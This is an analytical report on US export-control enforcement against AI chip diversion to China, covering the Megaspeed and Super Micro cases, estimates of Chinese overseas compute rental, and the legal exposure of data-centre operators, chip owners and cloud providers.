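Reporters who visited Megaspeed's premises found a nearly empty office in Singapore and a small Malaysian storefront with no engineers. According to Cotton's letter, employees there rarely saw the executives, who were mostly based in China. A cloud company doesn't need many people at its registered office, so the lack of staff is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotton's letter and much of Tom's Hardware's account are both based on an October 2025 New York Times investigation, so they don't independently confirm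 each other.

### What the inspectors found

The most reliable account of the US inquiry is a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), dated November 16. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring of chip sales found suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

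The joint statement gives no results from the June visit and doesn't mention an earlier inspection in late 2024, which only the press has reported. During that inspection, BIS officials reportedly found Nvidia servers and chips at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre still sealed in their shipping crates. Tom's Hardware calls this unusual for an AI data centre and suggests that the equipment may have been awaiting re-export.

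The crates are ambiguous evidence of diversion. AI servers lose value quickly, so an owner has a strong reason to switch them on, and idle stock is harder to explain when purchases total billions of dollars. But servers often arrive before the power, cooling or network equipment they need, and the crates show that at least some of the chips had reached Malaysia and were still there. To prove diversion, investigators would need to show that particular chips later left, for instance by finding their serial numbers in China, but no such match is public.

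Officials also found that the number of chips Megaspeed imported didn't match the data-centre capacity it had disclosed. MEXC's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation of December 2025, reports that the imports did not appear to match what was running in Megaspeed's known data centres.

A rough calculation shows why this comparison is useful. At an assumed price of $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, $4.6 billion would buy about 15,000 servers. They would need roughly 150 megawatts:

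$4.6 billion ÷ $300,000 ≈ 15,300 servers

15,300 × 10 kilowatts ≈ 153 megawatts

Megaspeed's best-documented space had less than half that much power. The calculation shows how large Megaspeed's data centres would have to be to use everything it imported, but not whether any chips are missing, or how many, because the company had other sites and presumably spent part of the money on other equipment.

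### Bridge Data Centres

That space was on a Malaysian campus belonging to Bridge Data Centres, an operator owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Bridge had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, enough to power about 55,000 H100s.

In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders in a memo that Megaspeed would no longer occupy space on the campus, according to people familiar with the memo cited by Bloomberg. Bridge gave the 68.4 megawatts to Zenplayer, a US-based cloud provider. It gave no reason for the change in the memo, which was connected with a $2.8 billion credit line. Tom's Hardware suggests that Bridge wanted to reassure its lenders and avoid scrutiny from Washington. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because Bridge was trying to borrow several billion dollars more for Malaysia and Thailand.

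Bridge ended Megaspeed's contract at least four months after the press reports of October 2025 and eight months after the US and Singaporean visit. It is unclear what Bridge knew about Megaspeed's servers before then, or whether the sealed crates were ever on its campus. Ending the contract protected Bridge from further association with Megaspeed, but it would not by itself reveal where any servers had gone. When a tenancy ends, the old tenant has a legitimate reason to remove its equipment, and a new tenant soon fills the hall.

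### Blacklisting without a finding of diversion

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) gives the legal basis as a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. BIS therefore did not have to prove diversion, and the rule does not find that any occurred. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) goes further, describing Megaspeed as a firm alleged by US authorities "to have diverted" chips to China.

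The list includes Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary that reportedly ran Megaspeed's facilities, but not Bridge. Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to a Reuters report that CNBC cited. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted controlled chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the day after the filing that his country's investigation was continuing. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary imported AI hardware and then exported it to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The answer would help show whether a data centre was used as a false destination. Malaysian customs may be better placed than BIS to find out, since the goods would have had to leave through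 a Malaysian port, airport or land border.

### The denials

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

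A complete census of the chips could largely settle the matter. If the law firm listed the serial number of every chip it found, someone could compare the list with the suppliers' records to identify any chips unaccounted for. The census's value depends on whether the firm, which Megaspeed is paying, handles the machines itself and whether it publishes its results or gives them to investigators.

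Nvidia defended Megaspeed in an October 2025 statement to CNBC, which CryptoRank reproduces. A spokesperson said that Nvidia had just visited several sites "yet again" and confirmed that "Megaspeed is running a small commercial cloud", as allowed by US rules. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, but the statement did not mention this. The two positions are compatible, since a supplier can cut off a customer under investigation without having found anything wrong. The description of the cloud as "small" is surprising, however, because Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts reserved at one campus.

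Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed itself stopped buying Nvidia hardware in mid-2025 and dropped plans to buy another $3.2 billion worth. The joint statement makes that decision look less voluntary.

Nvidia's assurances came under more suspicion in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, who is not related to him. She had left Megaspeed in August 2025, according to the company. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, less than two weeks after he stepped down, and that he testified to the Senate Banking Committee as chief executive on December 3. The relationship makes Nvidia's own site visits a poor substitute for an independent count, though it is not evidence that any chip reached China.

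The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, also reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". This account, which Public Trust Tracker summarises, is about how the government handled the inquiry and doesn't show where the chips are.

### Two billion, four billion or seven billion

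Press reports give very different sums for Megaspeed, partly because the sums cover different things. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) repeats two more figures from The Wall Street Journal.

| Amount | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $2 billion | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed obtained through Aivres, the server builder that also supplied Indosat | The New York Times, through Tom's Hardware |
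| More than $4 billion | Nvidia chips that Megaspeed bought | The Wall Street Journal, through Inquisitr |
| $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported from 2022 to 2025 | C4ADS |
| At least $7.5 billion | Nvidia chips that Megaspeed is suspected of "funneling" | Rogelberg, without an explanation of the method |
| Nearly $12 billion | Orders that Megaspeed arranged for chips meant for Chinese companies | The Wall Street Journal, through Inquisitr |

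The $4.6 billion figure is the best guide to how much hardware Megaspeed handled, because it covers imports over a stated period and is consistent with the Journal's "more than $4 billion". The period starts a year before Megaspeed's reported formation, perhaps because the business already existed under another name; BIS's rule lists "7Road International" as an alias. The $2 billion figure was published earlier and covers one supplier, so it may be less complete.

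The $7.5 billion figure exceeds the recorded imports by $2.9 billion, so it can't be the part of those imports that went missing. It may include orders, related companies or shipments outside the trade data. The $12 billion figure counts orders, and a company can arrange orders for chips that never arrive or that a Chinese customer will rent abroad.

Megaspeed imported roughly $4.6 billion of chips, but it would be wrong to say that it smuggled all of them to China. Some evidently ran in its data centres, some may have sat in crates, and some may have gone to China. Chinese customers may also have rented some remotely, perhaps lawfully.

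### Replica servers and the Super Micro indictment

American prosecutors have made much more specific allegations in another case. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of three men tied to Super Micro Computer, a large Californian server builder. The men are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a US citizen who co-founded the company, and two citizens of Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when the Department of Justice announced the charges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Super Micro itself is not charged.

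Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to send AI servers assembled in the United States to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the servers had already gone to China when inspectors came to check on them, and the conspirators had replaced them with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

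If the allegation is true, replicas can pass a routine inspection. An inspector who checks the serial numbers on the stickers against a list will find that they all match. The replicas are exposed only if someone opens them, switches them on or runs a workload on them. A tenant could also fool an operator who only walks down the aisle and counts the servers.

The indictment calls the Southeast Asian buyer "Company-1". People familiar with the matter identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company with a key part in Thailand's national AI effort, according to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). That role would have given it an obvious reason to order many servers. The same people said that Alibaba was one of several final customers. The replicas are part of a criminal charge, but the roles of OBON and Alibaba are only reported. The indictment names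 neither company, and US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing as of that report in May, according to The Edge Singapore's version of the story.

The Edge Singapore puts the value of the servers sold to OBON at $2.5 billion. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gives about $510 million for the servers that the defendants allegedly conspired to export to China. The larger figure includes servers sold to OBON whether or not they went on to China.

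The case is one of several. The US Commerce and Justice departments count seventeen defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration. Singapore has also brought charges, including against a Chinese national over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. That case appears to be separate from the Megaspeed inquiry.

### Traces in public records

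C4ADS looked for restricted chips in public documents, combining Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together the shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

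The Chinese records also show that universities and research institutions in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip. The chips were part of much larger contracts, worth millions of dollars each, and came through companies without recognised supplier credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

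These findings are good evidence that restricted chips reach China, because they come from the buyers' side as well as from shipping data. They are hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's 2025 public statement, quoted in Warren's letter, that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang said this before C4ADS published its study, but after other investigators had reported smuggling.

However, the 50 shipments are worth only about 0.3 percent of what Megaspeed imported. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips named in the documents and searched only six months of Chinese government records. It would miss smugglers who label GPUs as something else. The sample therefore probably over-represents small traders and careless paperwork, and it can't be used to estimate the total amount of smuggling.

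It is also unclear whether any of the 50 shipments had ever been inside a data centre. Trade data can show that a crate went from Malaysia to Hong Kong, but usually not whether it came from a rented hall, a warehouse or a shop. To link a shipment to a hosting site, an investigator would need the serial numbers of the chips in the crate and a record of those that were supposed to be in the hall.

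## How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

In 2026, Chinese companies probably rented computing power outside China equal to roughly one million H100 chips. Several published estimates are near that figure, but nobody has a count. Rentals leave only private contracts and bills, whereas a smuggled chip crosses a border and may leave a customs record. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US government agency was still mapping how Chinese AI firms rented Nvidia chips overseas.

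Researchers usually give total computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part newsletter analysis from the first half of 2026, calculates them by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the made-for-China H20 as about 0.15. This measure leaves out memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running trained models.

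### Estimates of the total

The most recent estimate comes from a December 2026 study by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative founded by Konstantin Pilz. The study describes six routes by which China gets AI computing power. About 13 percent of China's remote access comes from data centres inside the United States, according to Rogelberg's summary. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The study projects that by the end of 2026 the company will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

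These figures imply a rough total. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, 60,000 Blackwells equal 150,000 H100s. If ByteDance makes up between half and all of the US share, that share is between 150,000 and 300,000, and China's remote access worldwide is:

150,000 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 1.15 million

300,000 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 2.3 million

This is only a plausibility check, because any error in the ByteDance figure carries straight through to the result.

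Rogelberg, citing the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, writes that Chinese companies probably rent mostly in third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. But the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese investment in US data-centre computing to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. Renting 60,000 Blackwells would cost far less, about $1.6 billion a year at the $3.10 per chip per hour that Datasection's customer appears to pay, and even 200,000 would cost only about $5.4 billion. SemiAnalysis may be counting contracts that run for several years, or the cost of building data centres.

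ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to 1,026,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst listed known and reported clusters and gave each a range of possible sizes. The range is narrow for INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia, where the number of chips is known. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle, which has a wide range. The analyst then added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from all these ranges and adds them up. The multiplier is necessarily a guess, and ChinaTalk calls the result "the mother of all uncertainties".

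King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sought upper and lower bounds on the computing power Chinese companies rent. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Removing those that US frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and sorting out a residual category of buyers brings the total to about 9 million. Chinese companies would reach this bound only if they rented every AI chip on the commercial market.

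King's lower bound, 670,000, comes from press reports of Chinese companies' rentals. King also considers it the most likely figure if those reports are accurate. But reporters presumably miss some deals, so the real number is more likely above 670,000 than below.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also estimates about 1 million for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects much slower growth, with the largest Chinese cloud companies doubling their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. The two forecasts measure different things, and computing power can grow faster than leased space because newer chips do more work in the same space. The Institute for Progress also made its forecast before the US restricted remote access in November.

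King's and ChinaTalk's estimates of around 1 million are not fully independent. Both rely on Epoch AI's chip counts and many of the same press reports, so a large cluster that no journalist has found would be missing from both.

### Comparison with chips inside China

ChinaTalk also estimated how many chips China has obtained by other means. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or roughly an eighth of the world's AI computing power.

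| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |

Remote access is the largest source of computing power in these figures, but the ranges overlap so much that Chinese-made chips could easily provide more. The estimate for legal imports is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. These imports include about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s.

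The categories also differ in how useful the chips are. It is unclear whether Chinese-made chips perform as advertised, and Nvidia won't service smuggled ones. Delays over long distances don't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk thinks they probably do. During training, the heavy traffic is between chips in the same building, and the developer whose engineers flew hard drives to Malaysia went there to train a model. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

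As a check on the total, Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The match is also weak evidence of how much computing power China uses remotely, since the same total could come from fewer rented chips and more smuggled ones.

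Other estimates of smuggling are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) say in SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. At ten kilowatts per eight-chip server, 1.5 gigawatts can run 1.2 million H100s. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026.

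*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds that, in public trade data, China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers. This is good evidence that AI servers take this route in large numbers, but it can't show how many of them needed a licence and lacked one.

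The Institute for Progress estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is higher than ChinaTalk's figure, and expects it to reach 8.8 million in 2027. Remote access would grow from about 22 percent of the total to 32 percent. The consultancy Rhodium Group estimates in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, that the US would have 12 times China's computing power in 2027, instead of 6 times, if it closed off remote access and smuggling and stopped licensing H200 sales to China. If the US total is the same in both cases, those three sources would otherwise supply about half of China's computing power.

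### Turning megawatts into chips

Much of the available data on foreign data centres is in megawatts, because landlords seldom know or disclose which chips their tenants install. Analysts also define a data centre's capacity differently. Huxiu's *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一，承接新加坡溢出需求* (2026), an article on Johor's data centres, lists three estimates for neighbouring Singapore, ranging from about 1 gigawatt to nearly 2. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Several of the largest Chinese landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, so they don't publish the accounts that could show which estimates are right.

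Approved or leased power capacity may also be idle. Huxiu reports that Malaysia's main electricity company, TNB, had approved 8.3 gigawatts for 59 data-centre projects and connected 4.5 gigawatts, but the data centres were drawing only 1.054 gigawatts, or 23 percent of the connected capacity. Yet only 0.7 percent of Johor's data-centre space was vacant, so tenants evidently take space well before they fill it with running machines.

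The 838 megawatts that ByteDance has reserved with DayOne show how much the assumptions matter. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that the second row assumes different chips from the first.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All 838 megawatts run AI chips, in the mix that Epoch AI estimates for DayOne's Johor campus (about 1,235 H100-equivalents per megawatt) | 1,035,000 |
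| The chips are all H100s (800 per megawatt) | 670,000 |
| A quarter of the power goes to cooling and other equipment | 503,000 |
| Half of the remaining power runs ordinary servers for video and shopping | 251,000 |
| Only 23 percent of the capacity is in use | 58,000 |

The highest result is about 18 times the lowest. On the first assumption, a single company's leases with one landlord would match ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese remote access. The last row is probably too low for ByteDance, because the 23 percent covers all of TNB's projects, including ones that have barely opened. But the lease figures are consistent with all five results.

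The type of chip can make an even bigger difference to computing power per megawatt when the chip is Chinese. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts for AI computing equipment, but only about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If Colossus 2 used chips as inefficient as Huawei's, it would need about 4,100 megawatts to provide the same computing power, several times its actual capacity.

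### Who uses the chips, and who counts them

A lease in a Chinese company's name doesn't prove that people in China use the chips. ByteDance wanted the Aolani cluster partly to serve customers worldwide. It also owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's US business, and Rogelberg notes that some of ByteDance's US rentals may not support Chinese AI labs. Counting Chinese leases can also understate Chinese use, because the count leaves out Chinese end users who use chips through a Japanese or Malaysian tenant.

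Analysts can also count the same chip several times. Suppose Aolani installs a rack of 72 Blackwells in a hall that ByteDance leases from DayOne, and then rents the rack to ByteDance. The chips could appear in Malaysia's import data, in Aolani's fleet, in an estimate of DayOne's campus and in a press report about ByteDance. An analyst who added these up would get 288 chips instead of 72. An Oracle cluster in Johor could count as either American or Malaysian, depending on the question, because it belongs to an American provider but is in Malaysia.

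Cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies, though these figures would clear up much of the uncertainty. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King knows of no provider that shares such a figure with the US government.

None of these estimates separates colocation from data centres that cloud companies own. The reported deals give only a loose idea of colocation's share. Aolani's planned 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance and the 15,000 in Datasection's contracts would equal about 128,000 H100s, an eighth of ChinaTalk's total for remote access. Both companies seem to rent at least some of their space, but not all the buildings' owners are known. DayOne's Johor campus is certainly colocation, and Epoch AI estimates 584,000 H100-equivalents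 there, more than half of ChinaTalk's total, though some of those chips may serve customers who aren't Chinese. Colocation's share could therefore be small or well over half, but a large share is more likely because large projects are concentrated in Southeast Asia.

### The rush of November 2026

By early November 2026, Chinese companies were finding Nvidia chips harder to get. Nvidia had begun to limit how much business its cloud partners could do with Chinese customers, and Downing reported on November 9 that the black-market price of a B300 rack had jumped to $2.8 million.

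Three days later, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure capacity abroad. One major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in foreign computing power, and some companies had asked data-centre operators about reserving it. Smaller AI labs were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. The companies feared that the scandal around Jensen Huang would help the Remote Access Security Act, a US bill, already passed by the House of Representatives, that would restrict such rentals. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out that the story relies on three unnamed people. They described discussions and enquiries rather than signed leases, and gave no total that could be added to the estimates above.

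BIS issued its own restrictions on November 19, a week after the Reuters report, so the companies had little time to act. Data-centre operators that had signed Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. By early December, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Estimates of remote access made before November 19 therefore include planned clusters that may never open.

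## Who is responsible for end use: operators, chip owners, cloud providers and customers

No single company in a hosting chain is responsible for everything that happens on the chips. US law makes the exporter responsible for working out whether a shipment needs a licence and for obtaining one. The landlord, the compute provider and the customer seldom need a licence unless they move or sell chips themselves. Their main legal risk is dealing with chips they know are connected with a violation, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "knowledge" broadly.

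### The exporter

A chain can contain several exporters. In the Johor example, both the server builder and the Dutch company send the servers across a border, so each has to check its own shipment. According to BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, the relevant facts are the item's classification, destination, end user and end use, and any conduct, such as financing, that supports a weapons or military-intelligence project. On November 19, 2026, BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster.

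Greenberg Traurig notes that most US export controls carry strict liability, so a company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence has broken the rules even if it didn't realise it needed one. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

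A supplier's responsibility narrows once another company resells the chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have knowledge that it intends to divert the chips. The reseller is itself liable, even if it is foreign. BIS can by itself impose a civil penalty on a foreign company, but a criminal case requires an indictment and often extradition. Investigators may also need a foreign government's help to see the reseller's files.

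BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) recommends that exporters obtain the location of the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, the address where the chips will be installed, the name of the end user if it is not the customer, and a signed certificate. New customers should also supply a business licence. The exporter should ask the data centre to confirm in writing that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the building can run the servers. Ideally, the exporter should then visit the site or send an independent auditor.

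These steps are recommendations, but an exporter that skips them will find it harder to argue later that it had no reason for suspicion. The EAR do require exporters to keep transaction records for five years.

### What counts as knowledge

A company can "know" something under the EAR without being certain of it. The definition of knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", according to New York University's compliance and enforcement blog. Officials can infer this awareness if the company consciously disregarded or deliberately avoided facts.

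The wording dates from 1996, but BIS has recently used it more fully. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement in a case that depended on what the exporter had reason to know, not just on what it knew.

BIS's standing know-your-customer guidance sets out how exporters should apply the definition. If nothing about a transaction looks abnormal, an exporter may rely on what its customer says and need not investigate. If there is a red flag, it must ask about the end user, the end use and the destination. The exporter may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise it should withdraw or put the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. If it goes ahead anyway, BIS may conclude that it had knowledge.

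In the guidance, BIS also tells companies, "Do not self-blind." Its example is a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing who will use a product. Such a policy does not protect the company and usually makes the penalty worse. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge. If a data-centre technician sees another company's name on a tenant's customs papers and tells nobody, the operator may still be treated as having known about it.

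Several red flags in the guidance are relevant to hosted AI servers. One is an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, especially for advanced computing equipment, where a supplier would normally know. Another is an item with a doubtful licence history, which BIS applies to requests to install, service or upgrade the item as well as to sales. A third is a customer partly owned by blacklisted companies, in which case the exporter must work out what percentage they own. BIS suspended this third red flag until November 9, 2026, so it is in force again unless the agency extended the suspension.

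### General Prohibition Ten

The last of the EAR's ten general prohibitions applies well beyond exporters. A company that knows of a violation connected with a controlled item may not buy, sell or finance the item, or "store, use, loan, dispose of, transport, forward, or otherwise service" it. This holds whether the violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. The prohibition also applies to foreign companies, and no EAR licence exception overrides it.

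A Malaysian landlord could therefore break US law without owning a chip. But it would need to know of an actual or expected violation, and having a Chinese customer is not in itself a violation. When Aolani rented H100s to ByteDance in 2025, the building's owner could have known every detail of the deal without breaching General Prohibition Ten, as long as Aolani had obtained the chips lawfully. If a front company had bought the same chips for a Chinese parent without a licence, anyone who knew this and kept hosting them would have risked breaching it.

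A landlord in that position can't safely tell the tenant to take its servers away, because the prohibition also covers removing and transporting the item. Helping to move the servers could be a second violation. Under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, anyone may notify the agency's enforcement office of a violation and ask for permission to keep storing or servicing the item. If BIS grants it, the permitted activities are no longer violations. Sending the item back to the United States requires only a notification.

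Reporting someone else's violation is voluntary, but a colocation provider that discovers one and doesn't report it may still breach General Prohibition Ten every day that it keeps the servers running.

### The landlord's defence

Colocation operators have often assumed that export controls were their tenants' responsibility, and they can make a reasonable case for this. An operator supplies space and power. It doesn't choose, own or administer the servers, has no invoices for them, and has no general duty to verify what the tenant says.

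Greenberg Traurig warn operators that this assumption may no longer be appropriate. They write that even operators outside the United States may be liable if restricted GPUs or sanctioned users are present in their facilities, "even indirectly through tenants or sub-tenants".

That warning goes somewhat further than General Prohibition Ten, which requires knowledge as well as the presence of a chip. But an operator can't rely entirely on the knowledge requirement, because a separate provision forbids anyone to "permit" a violation, and its text does not mention knowledge. US authorities do not appear to have charged any colocation landlord merely for hosting a tenant's chips, so the limits of a defence based on lack of knowledge are largely untested.

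The defence is strongest for the owner of a powered shell who rarely enters the building. It is weaker for a retail operator whose technicians unpack servers, read serial numbers and replace parts. These technicians service the equipment in the ordinary sense of the word, and what they notice may count as the operator's knowledge.

An operator that has signed an attestation for an exporter is in an even weaker position, because it has made its own statement about the end user. The EAR forbid false or misleading statements in connection with an export, even if they reach BIS through another company.

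Greenberg Traurig suggests that operators find out which GPUs a tenant will install, who owns them, who can access them and for what purpose. An operator can ask for the chips' export classification, details of the licence or exception that covered them, certificates from the companies that shipped them, and the US exporter's electronic filing. It should review visitor logs and identity checks for contractors. The firm also recommends reading customers' press statements for signs that their use of the service contradicts their certificates. If an intermediary refuses to provide information, the operator should treat the refusal as a possible red flag, not an excuse.

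The more information a data centre operator collects, the more likely it is to find a red flag that it must then resolve, so some operators may feel safer collecting as little as possible. The ban on self-blinding only partly prevents this. It forbids a company to cut off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, but an operator doesn't normally receive its tenants' server invoices.

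### Compute providers and their customers

A compute provider has a contract with the company that logs in, or at least with a reseller, so it is much better placed than the colocation operator to know who is using the chips. The May 2025 guidance calls compute providers Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS) providers.

According to the guidance, a supplier may need a licence to provide chips to a compute provider that will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The same applies to transferring chips the provider already has. American citizens and companies may need a licence to support such training in any way. But all these requirements depend on knowledge that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A vision model for the Shenzhen robotics firm would not meet this test by itself.

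BIS also warned that it may put foreign companies that train models for Chinese customers on the Entity List if the models "could support" such uses, even without a violation of the EAR. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that this threatens companies that lacked the knowledge required for a violation. The "could support" standard is easy to meet, because a capable general-purpose model could support many kinds of military work. A listing might do more damage than a fine to a cloud company that depends on American chips.

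The guidance lists eleven new red flags for suppliers of advanced chips. The table shows how some of them might arise with hosted servers.

| Red flag | How it might arise |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Many AI cloud companies are newer than that, including Aolani, so honest buyers will often raise this flag |
| The supplier can't establish where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters | An offshore holding company or an investment fund owns the servers |
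| The customer shares an address with a blacklisted company | The two may be connected, or may be unrelated tenants of the same data centre |
| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | A start-up with no premises of its own gives its registered address |
| The data centre can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | A buyer orders 512 servers for a hall that can run about 300 |
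| A compute provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | It rents to a Chinese company, or to a reseller that won't name its customers |

Before November 2026, the last of these meant that a supplier had to investigate even business that needed no licence, because a compute provider that openly and lawfully rented to a Chinese company could not give the assurance. The supplier could still resolve the red flag, for example by establishing that the customer was a commercial developer with no military work. BIS also suggested that suppliers ask compute providers to attest that they were not giving Chinese-headquartered companies any access to chips for AI training. This attestation was stricter than the licence requirement, and a provider in Aolani's position could hardly have signed it if its customer wanted to train models.

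BIS also recommends additional scrutiny of data centres that can run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. At 10 kilowatts a server, that is about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 H100s. The three-megawatt hall in Johor is well below the threshold, but a building with four such halls is above it.

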